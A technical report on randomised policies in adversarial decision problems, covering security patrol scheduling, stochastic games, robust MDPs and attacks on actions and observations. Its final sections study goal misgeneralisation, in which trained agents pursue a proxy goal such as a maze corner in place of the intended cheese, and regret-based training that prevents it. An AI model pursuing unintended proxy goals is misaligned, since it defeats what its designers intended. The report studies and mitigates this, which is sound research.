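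Most published evaluations compare ARMOR's probabilities with uniform random schedules. Pita and colleagues calculate that on one Friday, three dog units scheduled by ARMOR gave the police an expected payoff of 1.37, while six units assigned uniformly gave −1.47. But they used the payoffs that ARMOR optimises, so with equal resources ARMOR could not have done worse than the uniform schedule. The size of its advantage is informative only if those payoffs are realistic.

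Taylor and colleagues also report evidence from outside the model. In a laboratory game, paid volunteers tried to take gold guarded by pirates, with information about the guards' strategy ranging from none to complete. ARMOR's schedules protected the gold better than uniform ones in every condition, though the volunteers may not have behaved like real attackers. At the airport, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints in January 2009. There is no public count from the earlier checkpoints, and a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of randomising because a larger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once.

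The arrests and the favourable reviews by security experts give some support for weighting patrols by the value of their targets, but they cannot show how many attacks ARMOR deterred. *Security Applications* (2009) notes that researchers often cannot run ideal controlled experiments on deployed systems of this kind.

### Keeping the draw secret

Taylor and colleagues argue that knowing about ARMOR does not make it less effective. This is true of knowing its probabilities, but not of knowing the schedule it has drawn for a particular day. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) calculates how much the police can lose if even part of the schedule leaks.

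In one example, two police units protect four targets. If an attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the police get 1 if a unit is there and −2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. Protecting each of the first two targets with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3 gives the police 0 on average wherever the attacker strikes. The police can achieve these probabilities by protecting targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, and targets 3 and 4 together otherwise. But if the attacker can see whether target 1 has a unit, they can tell which pair is unprotected and strike there, which lowers the police's expected payoff to −4/3.

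The best schedule under this leak gives the police −1/3. One unit always protects target 1, so the attacker no longer learns anything by looking at it. The other unit protects target 2 with probability 5/9 and each of the remaining targets with probability 2/9.

In the route game, if the adversary learns the draw in a fraction q of runs and otherwise knows only the probabilities, the 2/7 policy earns 30/7 − 20q/7. Starting from always taking B, increasing the probability of A by a small amount ε adds 8ε to the robot's reward when the draw stays secret and subtracts 2ε when it leaks. The robot should therefore keep the 2/7 policy as long as 8(1 − q) is greater than 2q, which means q is below 0.8. Above that, it should always take B.

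Most programs draw from a pseudorandom generator, which computes numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can compute every draw in advance. An adversary with this knowledge is action-aware, even though the robot's choices may still pass statistical tests for randomness, and the 2/7 policy earns only 10/7 against it. In online learning, an adversary that knows the seed can predict Exp3's actions as if Exp3 were deterministic, so the two-action argument applies again and Exp3's actual regret can grow linearly.

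This can happen by accident if a designer fixes the seed to make test runs repeatable and forgets to change it before deployment. An adversary that has recorded one run could then predict the next. To protect the guarantee, the designer needs a seed that the adversary cannot guess and a generator whose past outputs do not reveal its future ones. Cryptographic generators are designed to meet the second requirement, but many ordinary ones are not. However good the generator is, the adversary is action-aware if it can still place a roadblock after seeing the robot turn onto route B.

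### Environments that respond without being hostile

An environment can depend on the agent's policy without working against the agent. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers learn that a type of car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it more often. An experiment that chose between cautious and aggressive driving at random each day would miss this effect, because other drivers would not know which style the car was using.

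The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs and a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not its draw. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability x, that action earns 10x on average and taking both boxes earns 10x + 5. For any given policy, taking both is therefore worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns

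x(10x) + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

so the agent does best by always taking only the closed box.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. This resembles the agent's equilibrium conditions, with the environment's response replacing the adversary's strategy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. An agent that always takes both boxes has no standard regret, but its policy regret is 5 per round. This conflict between ratifiability and reward disappears in a zero-sum game against an opponent that sees the policy and always plays a best response, since only maximin policies can be ratifiable there.

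Value-based learners estimate the value of each action and choose highly valued actions more often as they learn. Bell and colleagues prove that the final policy must be ratifiable if such a learner never stops exploring, its estimates become accurate, and its policy converges. The learner cannot settle on taking only the closed box, although that would be best. If it stops exploring, the actions it still uses must be equally good, but an unused action may be better. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition.

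A learner may also fail to converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An ε-greedy learner takes its highest-valued action except when it occasionally explores, which it does less often over time. It therefore never mixes evenly and cannot converge here.

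A softmax learner gives higher-valued actions smoothly higher probabilities, so it can learn to mix. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of the problem in which the best policy is to choose Aleppo two times in three. Softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges, even though an even mixture is ratifiable. They mention that an agent could instead learn the value of whole policies rather than single actions. In principle this would let it learn to take only the closed box, but they leave open how practical it would be.

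## Decisions over many steps

The route game has so far covered a single delivery. A robot that makes many deliveries must also consider which state each choice leads to, and an adversary can lower its future rewards as well as its present one. The indifference principle still applies if the payoffs in each state include the value of everything that follows.

### Shapley's recursion

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players who move together through a set of states. In each state they choose actions simultaneously, and the two actions determine how much the second player pays the first and the probabilities of the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's model becomes an MDP if the second player has only one action in every state, and an ordinary matrix game if play stops after one round.

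Let V(s) be the most that the first player can guarantee from state s onward. If V were already known, the choice in s would be a matrix game. Its entry for actions i and j is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Qᵢⱼ(s) = r(s, i, j) + γ Σ P(s, i, j, s′) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

The minimax value of this matrix, written val, has to equal V(s):

V(s) = val Q(s).

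The Shapley operator, as Sorin calls it in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, maps a guess at V to the values of the resulting matrices. It is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the value of a game in place of the maximum over actions.

Exactly one V solves this equation, for the same reason as with the Bellman equation. The proof in Kalogiannis (2021), *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, uses the fact that if no entry of a matrix changes by more than d, the matrix's value changes by at most d. Different guesses at V therefore still converge when the value of a game replaces the maximum. If the first guess is 0 everywhere, applying the equation once gives the value of a game that stops after one round, applying it twice gives the value of a game that stops after two, and so on.

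Shapley used a chance of stopping in place of a discount factor, and it has the same effect. In his games, every pair of actions ends play with at least some fixed positive probability. If that minimum is 0.1 and no payoff is larger than 10, the expected total cannot exceed 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 + …, which is 100.

Each player has an optimal stationary strategy, which is to use an optimal mixed strategy for the current state's matrix in every round. To see why, suppose the game stops after t rounds and the second player then pays the first the value V of the state they have reached. In the last round, the first player's strategy guarantees at least V of the current state, by the definition of the matrix. The same is then true one round earlier, and so on back to the start. This holds even if the second player remembers the whole game and changes tactics every round. The real game differs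 only in what happens after t rounds, and because of discounting, that difference shrinks to zero as t grows.

The equilibrium conditions for a single choice therefore hold in each state, with Q(s) in place of the payoff matrix. All actions that the agent uses in a given state have the same total value against the adversary's equilibrium strategy, although their immediate rewards may differ.

### The repeated route game

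Suppose the robot now makes one delivery after another, with a discount factor of 0.5. If the robot takes route A and the adversary has disturbed A, it earns 0 and the episode ends. Every other outcome returns the robot to the start for another delivery. The problem has only one state, so the only unknown value is V.

| | Adversary disturbs A | Adversary disturbs B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes A | 0 | 10 + V/2 |
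| Robot takes B | 6 + V/2 | 2 + V/2 |

If the robot takes A with probability x, the adversary is indifferent when

(1 − x)(6 + V/2) = 2 + 8x + V/2, so x = 4/(14 + V/2).

Both sides must also equal V, which gives V = 4 + 16x. Combining the two equations gives 2x² + 4x − 1 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.225, so V ≈ 7.60.

With a single delivery, the robot took A with probability 2/7, or about 0.286. It now takes A less often because a disturbance there also makes it lose all later deliveries, which are worth V/2, or about 3.80. If it kept to 2/7, the adversary could disturb A every time and limit the robot's expected return to 6.67. The adversary also disturbs A less often, about 45% of the time instead of 57%, because a smaller risk deters the robot when the loss is larger.

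Under the robot's best policy, the immediate rewards are no longer equal. The robot earns 4.65 on average in the current round if the adversary disturbs A and 3.80 if it disturbs B. The adversary is still indifferent between the two because disturbing A also has a 22% chance of ending the episode. A designer who equalised only the immediate rewards would get 2/7 again.

The best deterministic guarantee is 4, which the robot gets by always taking B and earning at least 2 per round. Switching routes according to a fixed plan does not help, because a policy-aware adversary can predict the plan.

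Starting the recursion from V = 0 gives values of 4.29, 6.13, 6.94 and 7.30 for games of one to four deliveries. On the first delivery of these games, the robot takes A with probability 0.286, 0.248, 0.234 and 0.229. It takes the most risk when it has only one delivery left and no later rewards to lose.

Raising the discount factor makes later deliveries matter more and has a larger effect:

| Discount factor | Probability of taking A | Value | Best deterministic guarantee |
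|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 4.29 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 7.60 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.102 | 28.14 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.018 | 214.16 | 200 |

Randomising more than doubles the guarantee for a single delivery but adds only about 7% at a discount factor of 0.99. A disturbed A ends the episode, so a very patient robot almost always takes B, because even a small chance of losing all future reward outweighs the higher reward on A. If the robot always returned to the start instead, it would face the same choice every time, and the best policy would remain 2/7 at any discount factor.

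Stationary policies may no longer be enough if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. In the Big Match, the adversary chooses heads or tails in each round and the agent guesses which. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, but the first time the agent guesses tails, its reward from that round repeats forever. If a stationary policy guesses tails with positive probability, the adversary can always choose heads, so the agent eventually guesses tails and earns 0 from then on. If the policy never guesses tails, the adversary can always choose tails, and the agent again earns 0. An agent that adjusts its guesses to the adversary's past choices can guarantee an average arbitrarily close to 1/2.

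### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

In a robust MDP, the adversary chooses the dynamics from an uncertainty set, and the agent looks for the maximin policy, the one with the best worst case. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) construct the set from past observations as a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The maximin policy then does at least as well as its worst case over this region, with at least 95% confidence.

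Whether the agent needs to randomise depends on how the adversary's choices are connected. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare three assumptions:

- An (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary choose the dynamics separately for every pair of state and action.
- An s-rectangular set lets it choose separately for every state, but a single choice fixes what follows each of the actions available there.
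- In a non-rectangular set, the choice in one state can also restrict the choices in others. (Wang and colleagues call this "general rectangular".)

They illustrate s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets with a shop that orders stock without knowing the next day's demand. If demand does not depend on the order size, the adversary should have to choose one demand distribution for each stock level, which makes the set s-rectangular. An (s, a)-rectangular adversary could choose a separate distribution for each order size, making demand low after a large order and high after a small one. That is usually too pessimistic for a shop, but separate choices are reasonable for a car at a junction, where turning left and turning right lead to roads with different traffic.

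For an s-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over x of min over p of Σₐ xₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(a, s′) V(s′)].

Here x gives the agent's action probabilities in state s, and p is one choice of dynamics for all the actions in that state. This defines another zero-sum game in each state. If the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, the adversary can minimise each term in square brackets separately, so every action has a worst-case value that doesn't depend on x. The agent then loses nothing by always taking the action with the highest worst-case value, as with the action-aware adversary in the single delivery.

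If the adversary has to make one choice for all the actions in a state, randomising can do strictly better. Wang and colleagues credit this result to Wiesemann and colleagues. In the route game, for example, the adversary has to disturb either A or B, and making one route worse makes the other better. If it could disturb both at once, the robot would be as badly off as against an action-aware adversary. The robot should then always take B, which guarantees 2 for a single delivery and 4 in the repeated game with discount factor 0.5.

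These are also the best deterministic guarantees when the adversary can disturb only one route. A stationary deterministic policy uses one action in each state, so an s-rectangular adversary can choose the dynamics that are worst for that action and ignore the others. The limit on the adversary helps the agent only if the agent randomises or can use past information that the adversary cannot react to.

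### When the recursion misses the value of memory

The repeated route game assumed that the adversary could choose a new disturbance for each delivery. Suppose it must instead disturb the same route every time, and the robot knows this but does not know which route. The robust Bellman equation doesn't change, so it still gives 7.60. But the robot can take B on its first delivery and find out from the reward which route the adversary has disturbed:

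- A reward of 6 means that A is disturbed. The robot stays on B and earns 6 on every delivery, for a total of 12.
- A reward of 2 means that B is disturbed. The robot switches to A and earns 10 on every later delivery, also for a total of 12.

No policy can guarantee more than 12, because that is the most the robot can earn when the adversary always disturbs A. The robot therefore needs to remember its first reward, but it doesn't need to randomise.

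The adversary can prevent this by fixing a probability of disturbing A and making a new draw for each delivery. If that probability is about 0.45, each route is worth 7.60 on every delivery, and knowing the probability does not help the robot. An uncertainty set that contains all such mixtures is convex, but the set with only "always A" and "always B" is not, so the robot can benefit from learning which member it faces.

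Wang and colleagues work out when the recursion gives the correct guarantee. They let the agent and the adversary each base their choices on the whole history, on only the current state and the number of steps taken, or on only the current state. An adversary that uses only the current state must make the same choice every time that state occurs. The agent can always guarantee at least the recursion's value, and in five of the 36 combinations they consider, they find examples where it can guarantee more.

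| Uncertainty set and agent | When the recursion can miss reward |
|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | Never |
| s-rectangular and convex, agent may randomise | Never |
| s-rectangular and not convex, agent may randomise | The adversary repeats its choices, and the agent can use the history or the step number |
| s-rectangular, agent must act deterministically | The agent can use more of the past than the adversary can |

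Their first example closely resembles the two-action task from the start of the report, where an agent that learned from its first result earned more than one that flipped a coin at every visit. Another example shows that the number of steps alone can be enough. An agent starts in a state I and wants to reach B, which pays 0.6 on every step. The third state, C, pays nothing, and the agent can leave neither B nor C. The adversary has two options:

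| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Stay in I | B or C, equally likely |
| a₂ | I or B, equally likely | I or C, equally likely |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the recursion gives a value of 1 from I, which the agent can guarantee by taking a₁ with probability 3/4. But it can guarantee 1.2 without randomising, by taking a₁ on the first step and a₂ from then on. If the agent is still in I on the second step, the adversary must have chosen the first option, for which a₂ is the right action. This policy earns 1.6 against the first option and 1.2 against the second.

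A deterministic agent can also use a chance event in the environment in place of a random number generator, as the robot did with its battery charge. In another of their examples, the agent passes through one of two states with equal probability before it reaches a state where it must repeatedly choose between two actions. It remembers which of the two states it visited and always takes the action associated with that state. An adversary that can use only the current state and the step number sees each action as equally likely. The agent therefore guarantees an average of 0, whereas the recursion for deterministic policies gives a negative value.

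Wang and colleagues also propose a policy for adversaries that must repeat their choices. It explores for 1/√(1 − γ) steps, trying every action in every state, then estimates the dynamics and acts as though the estimates were correct. The exploration takes 10 steps at γ = 0.99 and 100 at 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the policy's average loss per step, relative to the best guarantee, goes to zero.

This result assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary has chosen. The repeated route game violates this assumption because trying A when it is disturbed ends the episode. The robot can learn safely in that game only because the reward on B also reveals what has happened to A.

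Wang and colleagues point out that many papers on robust learning describe an adversary that keeps one choice forever, but rely on older proofs about an adversary that can change its choice at every step. This mismatch doesn't matter for (s, a)-rectangular sets, where the guarantee is the same against both adversaries. For other sets, a designer who expects a fixed but unknown environment may be giving up reward by using a stationary policy.

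### Uncertainty shared between states

A non-rectangular set can link the adversary's choices in different states. Suppose the robot makes one delivery in the morning and one in the evening, and its total reward is the undiscounted sum. The morning trip has the usual payoffs. In the evening the two routes' payoffs are swapped, so B is the fast, exposed route and A is the safer one.

If the adversary can choose a disturbance separately for each trip, the robot can guarantee 30/7 per trip, or about 8.57 in total, by taking the fast route with probability 2/7 each time. If the adversary must instead disturb the same route all day, the robot can guarantee a total of 10 without randomising, by taking A in the morning and B in the evening. It then earns 0 on one trip and 10 on the other, whichever route is disturbed.

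The robot can do even better if it remembers the morning's reward, since this reveals which route the adversary has disturbed. In the evening it should take B if the disturbance is on A, and A if the disturbance is on B. These choices earn 10 and 6. The four possible totals are:

| | A disturbed all day | B disturbed all day |
|---|---|---|
| Morning on A, then the best evening route | 10 | 16 |
| Morning on B, then the best evening route | 16 | 8 |

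Taking A in the morning with probability 4/7 gives an expected total of 88/7, or about 12.57, in both columns. Without randomising, the robot could guarantee only 10, so in this case it benefits from both memory and randomness.

With many states and arbitrary connections between them, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large problem efficiently. Treating the set as rectangular is easier and still gives a valid guarantee if the larger set contains all the original possibilities. However, the guarantee may be too low, as 8.57 is in the example.

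A deterministic policy can be optimal even when the transition probabilities in different states are connected. In an r-rectangular set, one of several intermediate assumptions, the transition probabilities are fixed mixtures of r underlying distributions, and the adversary chooses each of these separately. If the rewards are known, the worst choice for each distribution is the one that puts the most probability on states with low values. This choice is the same in every state and after every action, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. The need to randomise depends on whether the adversary has to trade off harm in one place against harm in another. Wang and colleagues leave open how far their results extend to non-rectangular sets in general.

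### Attacks on actions

An adversary can also interfere with the agent's actions before they take effect. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, compare two models of this. In the probabilistic model, the adversary replaces the agent's action with its own with probability α. In the noisy model, the environment always carries out a weighted average of the two actions, (1 − α)b + αb̄, where b is the agent's action and b̄ is the adversary's. The first resembles an occasional sudden push on a robot, and the second a continuous force.

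In the probabilistic model, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal. Let q(a) be the worth of carrying out action a in the current state, including what follows. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities π and the adversary with probabilities π̄, the expected worth is

(1 − α) Σₐ π(a)q(a) + α Σₐ π̄(a)q(a).

The agent affects only the first sum, and the adversary affects only the second. The adversary should take the action with the lowest q whatever the agent does, so the agent can take the action with the highest q. Tessler and colleagues also show that this model is a special case of a robust MDP with a rectangular set.

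The noisy model has no such separation, because how good an action is for the adversary depends on the agent's action. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may have to be stochastic. For example, suppose a robot must avoid a pillar directly in front of it and can steer anywhere from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). Its reward is the square of the steering that the environment carries out, and α is 1/2.

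If the robot always steers hard right, the adversary can steer hard left and cancel it, leaving a reward of 0. The adversary can cancel any other fixed choice in the same way. If the robot instead flips a fair coin between hard left and hard right, its expected reward is

½ [(1 + b̄)/2]² + ½ [(−1 + b̄)/2]² = (1 + b̄²)/4,

which is at least 1/4. It cannot guarantee more, since the adversary can always choose b̄ = 0, which halves the steering and leaves a reward of at most 1/4. In the probabilistic model with the same α, always steering hard right would guarantee 1/2, because the adversary would have control only half the time.

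### Attacks on observations

In other cases the agent's actions work as intended, but an adversary changes what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that reports a different state to the agent, chosen from a permitted set. For instance, a car might receive the wrong position from its navigation system. The agent chooses its action based on the reported state, but the next state depends on that action and the true state.

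The example has three states arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving on from S₁ and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99 and correct observations, the agent should leave S₁ and stay in S₂ or S₃. It then earns 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100 from any starting state.

Now let the adversary report any state it likes. It can report S₂ when the agent is in S₁, so that the agent stays, and S₁ when the agent is in S₂ or S₃, so that it moves on. The policy that was optimal with correct observations then earns 0 everywhere. The adversary can do the same to any deterministic policy that stays in one reported state and moves on in another. Only two deterministic policies are left:

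| Policy | Value from S₁ | Value from S₂ | Value from S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for correct observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay or move on with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The 50/50 policy uses the same probabilities whatever the adversary reports, so false reports have no effect on it. Every deterministic policy does worse than the 50/50 policy from at least one state, and Zhang and colleagues use this to show that deterministic policies are not always sufficient. But always staying earns twice as much as the 50/50 policy from S₂ and S₃. If all three starting states are equally likely, always staying earns 66.67 on average, compared with 50 for the 50/50 policy.

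Randomising has a clearer advantage if the agent always starts in S₁. A policy that stays 90% of the time, whatever it observes, earns about 60.7 from S₁, while the best deterministic policy earns 33.67. Under the random policy, the agent soon leaves S₁ by chance and then spends most of its time collecting rewards in S₂ and S₃. This policy also earns more than the 50/50 policy when starting from S₂ or S₃. Varying the probability with the reported state would not help, because the adversary could always report whichever state led to the worst behaviour.

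The example also proves that an observation-robust MDP may have no optimal policy among those that use only the current observation, if "optimal" means best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, as always staying does. It can do so only by staying with certainty after every report, but then it earns 0 from S₁, where the coin flip earns 50. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one policy is best from every state. If the starting state is known, an agent can still look for the policy with the best worst case from that state. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at other definitions of optimality or at policies that use the history.

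They also limit how much an adversary can reduce a policy's value. The loss is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and a report that the adversary may substitute for it. D is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for policies with no actions in common. The bound supports training an agent to behave similarly after similar observations, but it doesn't favour random policies as such. Always staying has D = 0 too.

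The bound is also very loose when the discount factor is high. In the three-state example, it equals 19,802 × D, although no policy can earn more than 100. It rules out a total loss only if D is below about 0.005.

In all these settings, randomising can help when the adversary must make one choice that affects several of the agent's possible actions, and when the most harmful choice depends on how likely the agent is to take each one.

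| Setting | What the adversary controls | Is randomness needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Known MDP | Nothing | No |
| Zero-sum stochastic game | Its own action in each state, chosen without seeing the agent's draw | Often, but not if every state's matrix has a pure saddle point |
| (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP | The dynamics, separately for each action | No |
| s-rectangular robust MDP | The dynamics, with one choice for all the actions in a state | Sometimes; memory can also help if the adversary must repeat its choice |
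| Non-rectangular robust MDP | The dynamics, with choices connected across states | Sometimes, and possibly together with memory |
| Probabilistic action-robust MDP | The whole action, with probability α | No |
| Noisy action-robust MDP | Part of every action | Sometimes |
| Observation-robust MDP | The state that the agent observes | Sometimes, and no single policy may be best from every state |

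## Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

A maximin policy maximizes the agent's worst-case reward over the uncertainty set, however much more the agent could earn in the other environments. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2018) objects that such policies can be too cautious. Its example is a person who can either found a startup, which may make a fortune or go bankrupt, or teach at a school for a low but safe income. Suppose teaching always earns 40, and the startup earns 200 if investors are generous and 0 if they aren't. The maximin choice is always to teach, even if the startup could earn 2,000.

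Derman and colleagues average over the uncertainty set instead of taking the worst case. The designer chooses a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, and the agent trains as though the average transition probabilities were the true ones. This is exact if the environment redraws its dynamics at every step. In the example, the person should found the startup if the chance of generous investors is above 1/5. The averaged problem is an ordinary MDP, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. But the agent loses its worst-case guarantee, and the designer has to supply the distribution.

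Minimax regret needs no distribution. The regret of a policy in a given environment is the best return that any policy could earn there, minus the return that this policy earns. The objective is

min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of [max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P)].

A person who always teaches has a regret of 160 if investors are generous, while a person who always founds the startup has a regret of 40 if they aren't. Founding it with probability 0.8 gives an expected regret of 32 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case expected regret possible. If the startup could earn 2,000, the probability that minimizes worst-case regret would rise to 0.98. Worst-case regret can therefore be as sensitive to a far-fetched good outcome as maximin reward is to a far-fetched bad one.

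### The route game with regret

In the route game, the best reward is 6 if the adversary disturbs A and 10 if it disturbs B. Subtracting each reward from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| | Adversary disturbs A | Adversary disturbs B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes A | 6 | 0 |
| Robot takes B | 0 | 8 |

If the robot takes A with probability x, its expected regret is 6x in the left column and 8(1 − x) in the right. These are equal at x = 4/7, where both are 24/7, or about 3.43. The robot takes the fast route twice as often as under maximin reward, although the indifference principle gives both probabilities.

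The adversary still disturbs A with probability 4/7. In each column, we compute regret by subtracting both routes' rewards from the same number, so the difference between the routes stays the same size and the robot is still indifferent at that probability.

| Policy | Reward if A disturbed | Reward if B disturbed | Worst reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
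| Always B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A with probability 2/7 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 5.71 |
| A with probability 4/7 | 2.57 | 6.57 | 2.57 | 3.43 |

The best deterministic policy depends on the objective, since always taking B has the better worst-case reward and always taking A has the lower worst-case regret. Under either objective, randomising between A and B does better than the best deterministic policy.

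The better objective for the robot depends on where the disturbance comes from. A hostile opponent that knows the robot follows the 4/7 policy would disturb A every time, leaving the robot with 2.57 instead of the 4.29 that the 2/7 policy guarantees. If the disturbance comes from road works unrelated to the robot, the 4/7 policy earns more than the 2/7 policy whenever the chance of a disturbance on A is below 4/7.

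Regret also depends on options that the agent never uses. Suppose a third route earns 12 if the adversary disturbs A and −20 if it disturbs B. The robot should avoid this route under either objective, and the maximin policy still takes A with probability 2/7. But the new route raises the best possible reward when A is disturbed from 6 to 12, so the regret of both original routes rises by 6 in that case. The minimax-regret policy now takes A with probability only 1/7. A designer who uses regret therefore has to decide which alternatives are worth comparing against.

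### When one environment is hopeless

Suppose a storm can also block both routes, so that the robot earns 0 whatever it does. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of 0, so every policy is maximin, including always taking A, and maximin reward gives no reason to choose among them. The same problem arises if both routes earn 1 in a storm. No policy can then guarantee more than 1, and any policy that takes A at most five times in six guarantees 1, so all of these policies are maximin.

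In a storm both routes have zero regret, because the robot could not have done better. The adversary gains nothing by choosing the storm, and the minimax-regret policy still takes A with probability 4/7. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) uses regret because an unrestricted adversary could otherwise win trivially by making all rewards zero.

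### Regret as a way to choose training levels

Reinforcement learning often trains an agent on many versions of an environment, called levels, such as mazes with different walls. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws the levels from a fixed distribution. Dennis and colleagues proposed regret-based unsupervised environment design in 2020, with a method called PAIRED. In this approach, an adversary keeps changing the distribution to favour levels on which the agent's regret seems high. An unsolvable maze has no regret, and neither does one that the agent already solves as fast as possible, so the adversary looks for levels that the agent could solve but doesn't. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate regret, which PAIRED does by training a second policy.

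*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies the idea to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. This proxy goal earns almost full reward in training but fails once the cheese is elsewhere.

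A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the maximum. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

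Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, this policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and lose more than βC of the true return there. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing training levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

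Minimax regret rules this out. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best under any deployment distribution. The proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every distribution has worst-case regret of at most ε.

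The two results use the same ε, but a regret of at most 0.01 on every level is much harder to achieve than an average loss of 0.01. The result about average return shows only that training can produce a misgeneralising policy, not that it will. The proof about regret does not require a stochastic policy, since a deterministic policy that acts optimally on every level has zero regret.

Randomness matters again when the agent cannot see the level, just as the robot cannot see which route the adversary has disturbed. Some regret is then unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by the difference between the minimum worst-case regret and the lowest regret achievable under the deployment distribution. If every deployment disturbs A, always taking B has no regret, so this difference is 24/7. The 4/7 policy loses that much, because it earns 18/7 where always taking B earns 6. Abdel Sadek and colleagues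 suggest that Beukman and colleagues' 2024 refinement of minimax regret could address this weakness.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three sets of computer-generated mazes, where the agent could see the whole maze. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents on distinguishing mazes.

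| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomisation generalised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation did well on non-distinguishing mazes but kept pursuing the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. Goal misgeneralisation therefore explains their failures better than a general lack of skill.

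They compared it with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay draws mazes from the same training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the mazes it keeps, such as adding or removing walls. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based agents generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing mazes, and some did so with fewer.

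ACCEL did best when the researchers calculated each maze's highest possible return with a graph algorithm. This version was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes they tested, down to one in 100,000. Designers can rarely calculate this maximum in realistic tasks. The more practical estimator subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved on that maze.

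The practical estimator failed in Keys and Chests, where domain randomisation did better than ACCEL. Distinguishing mazes in this environment have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. If the agent has never done well on a maze, the estimate of the best possible return is close to the agent's own poor return. The estimated regret is then low, and the adversary passes over the maze even though its true regret is high.

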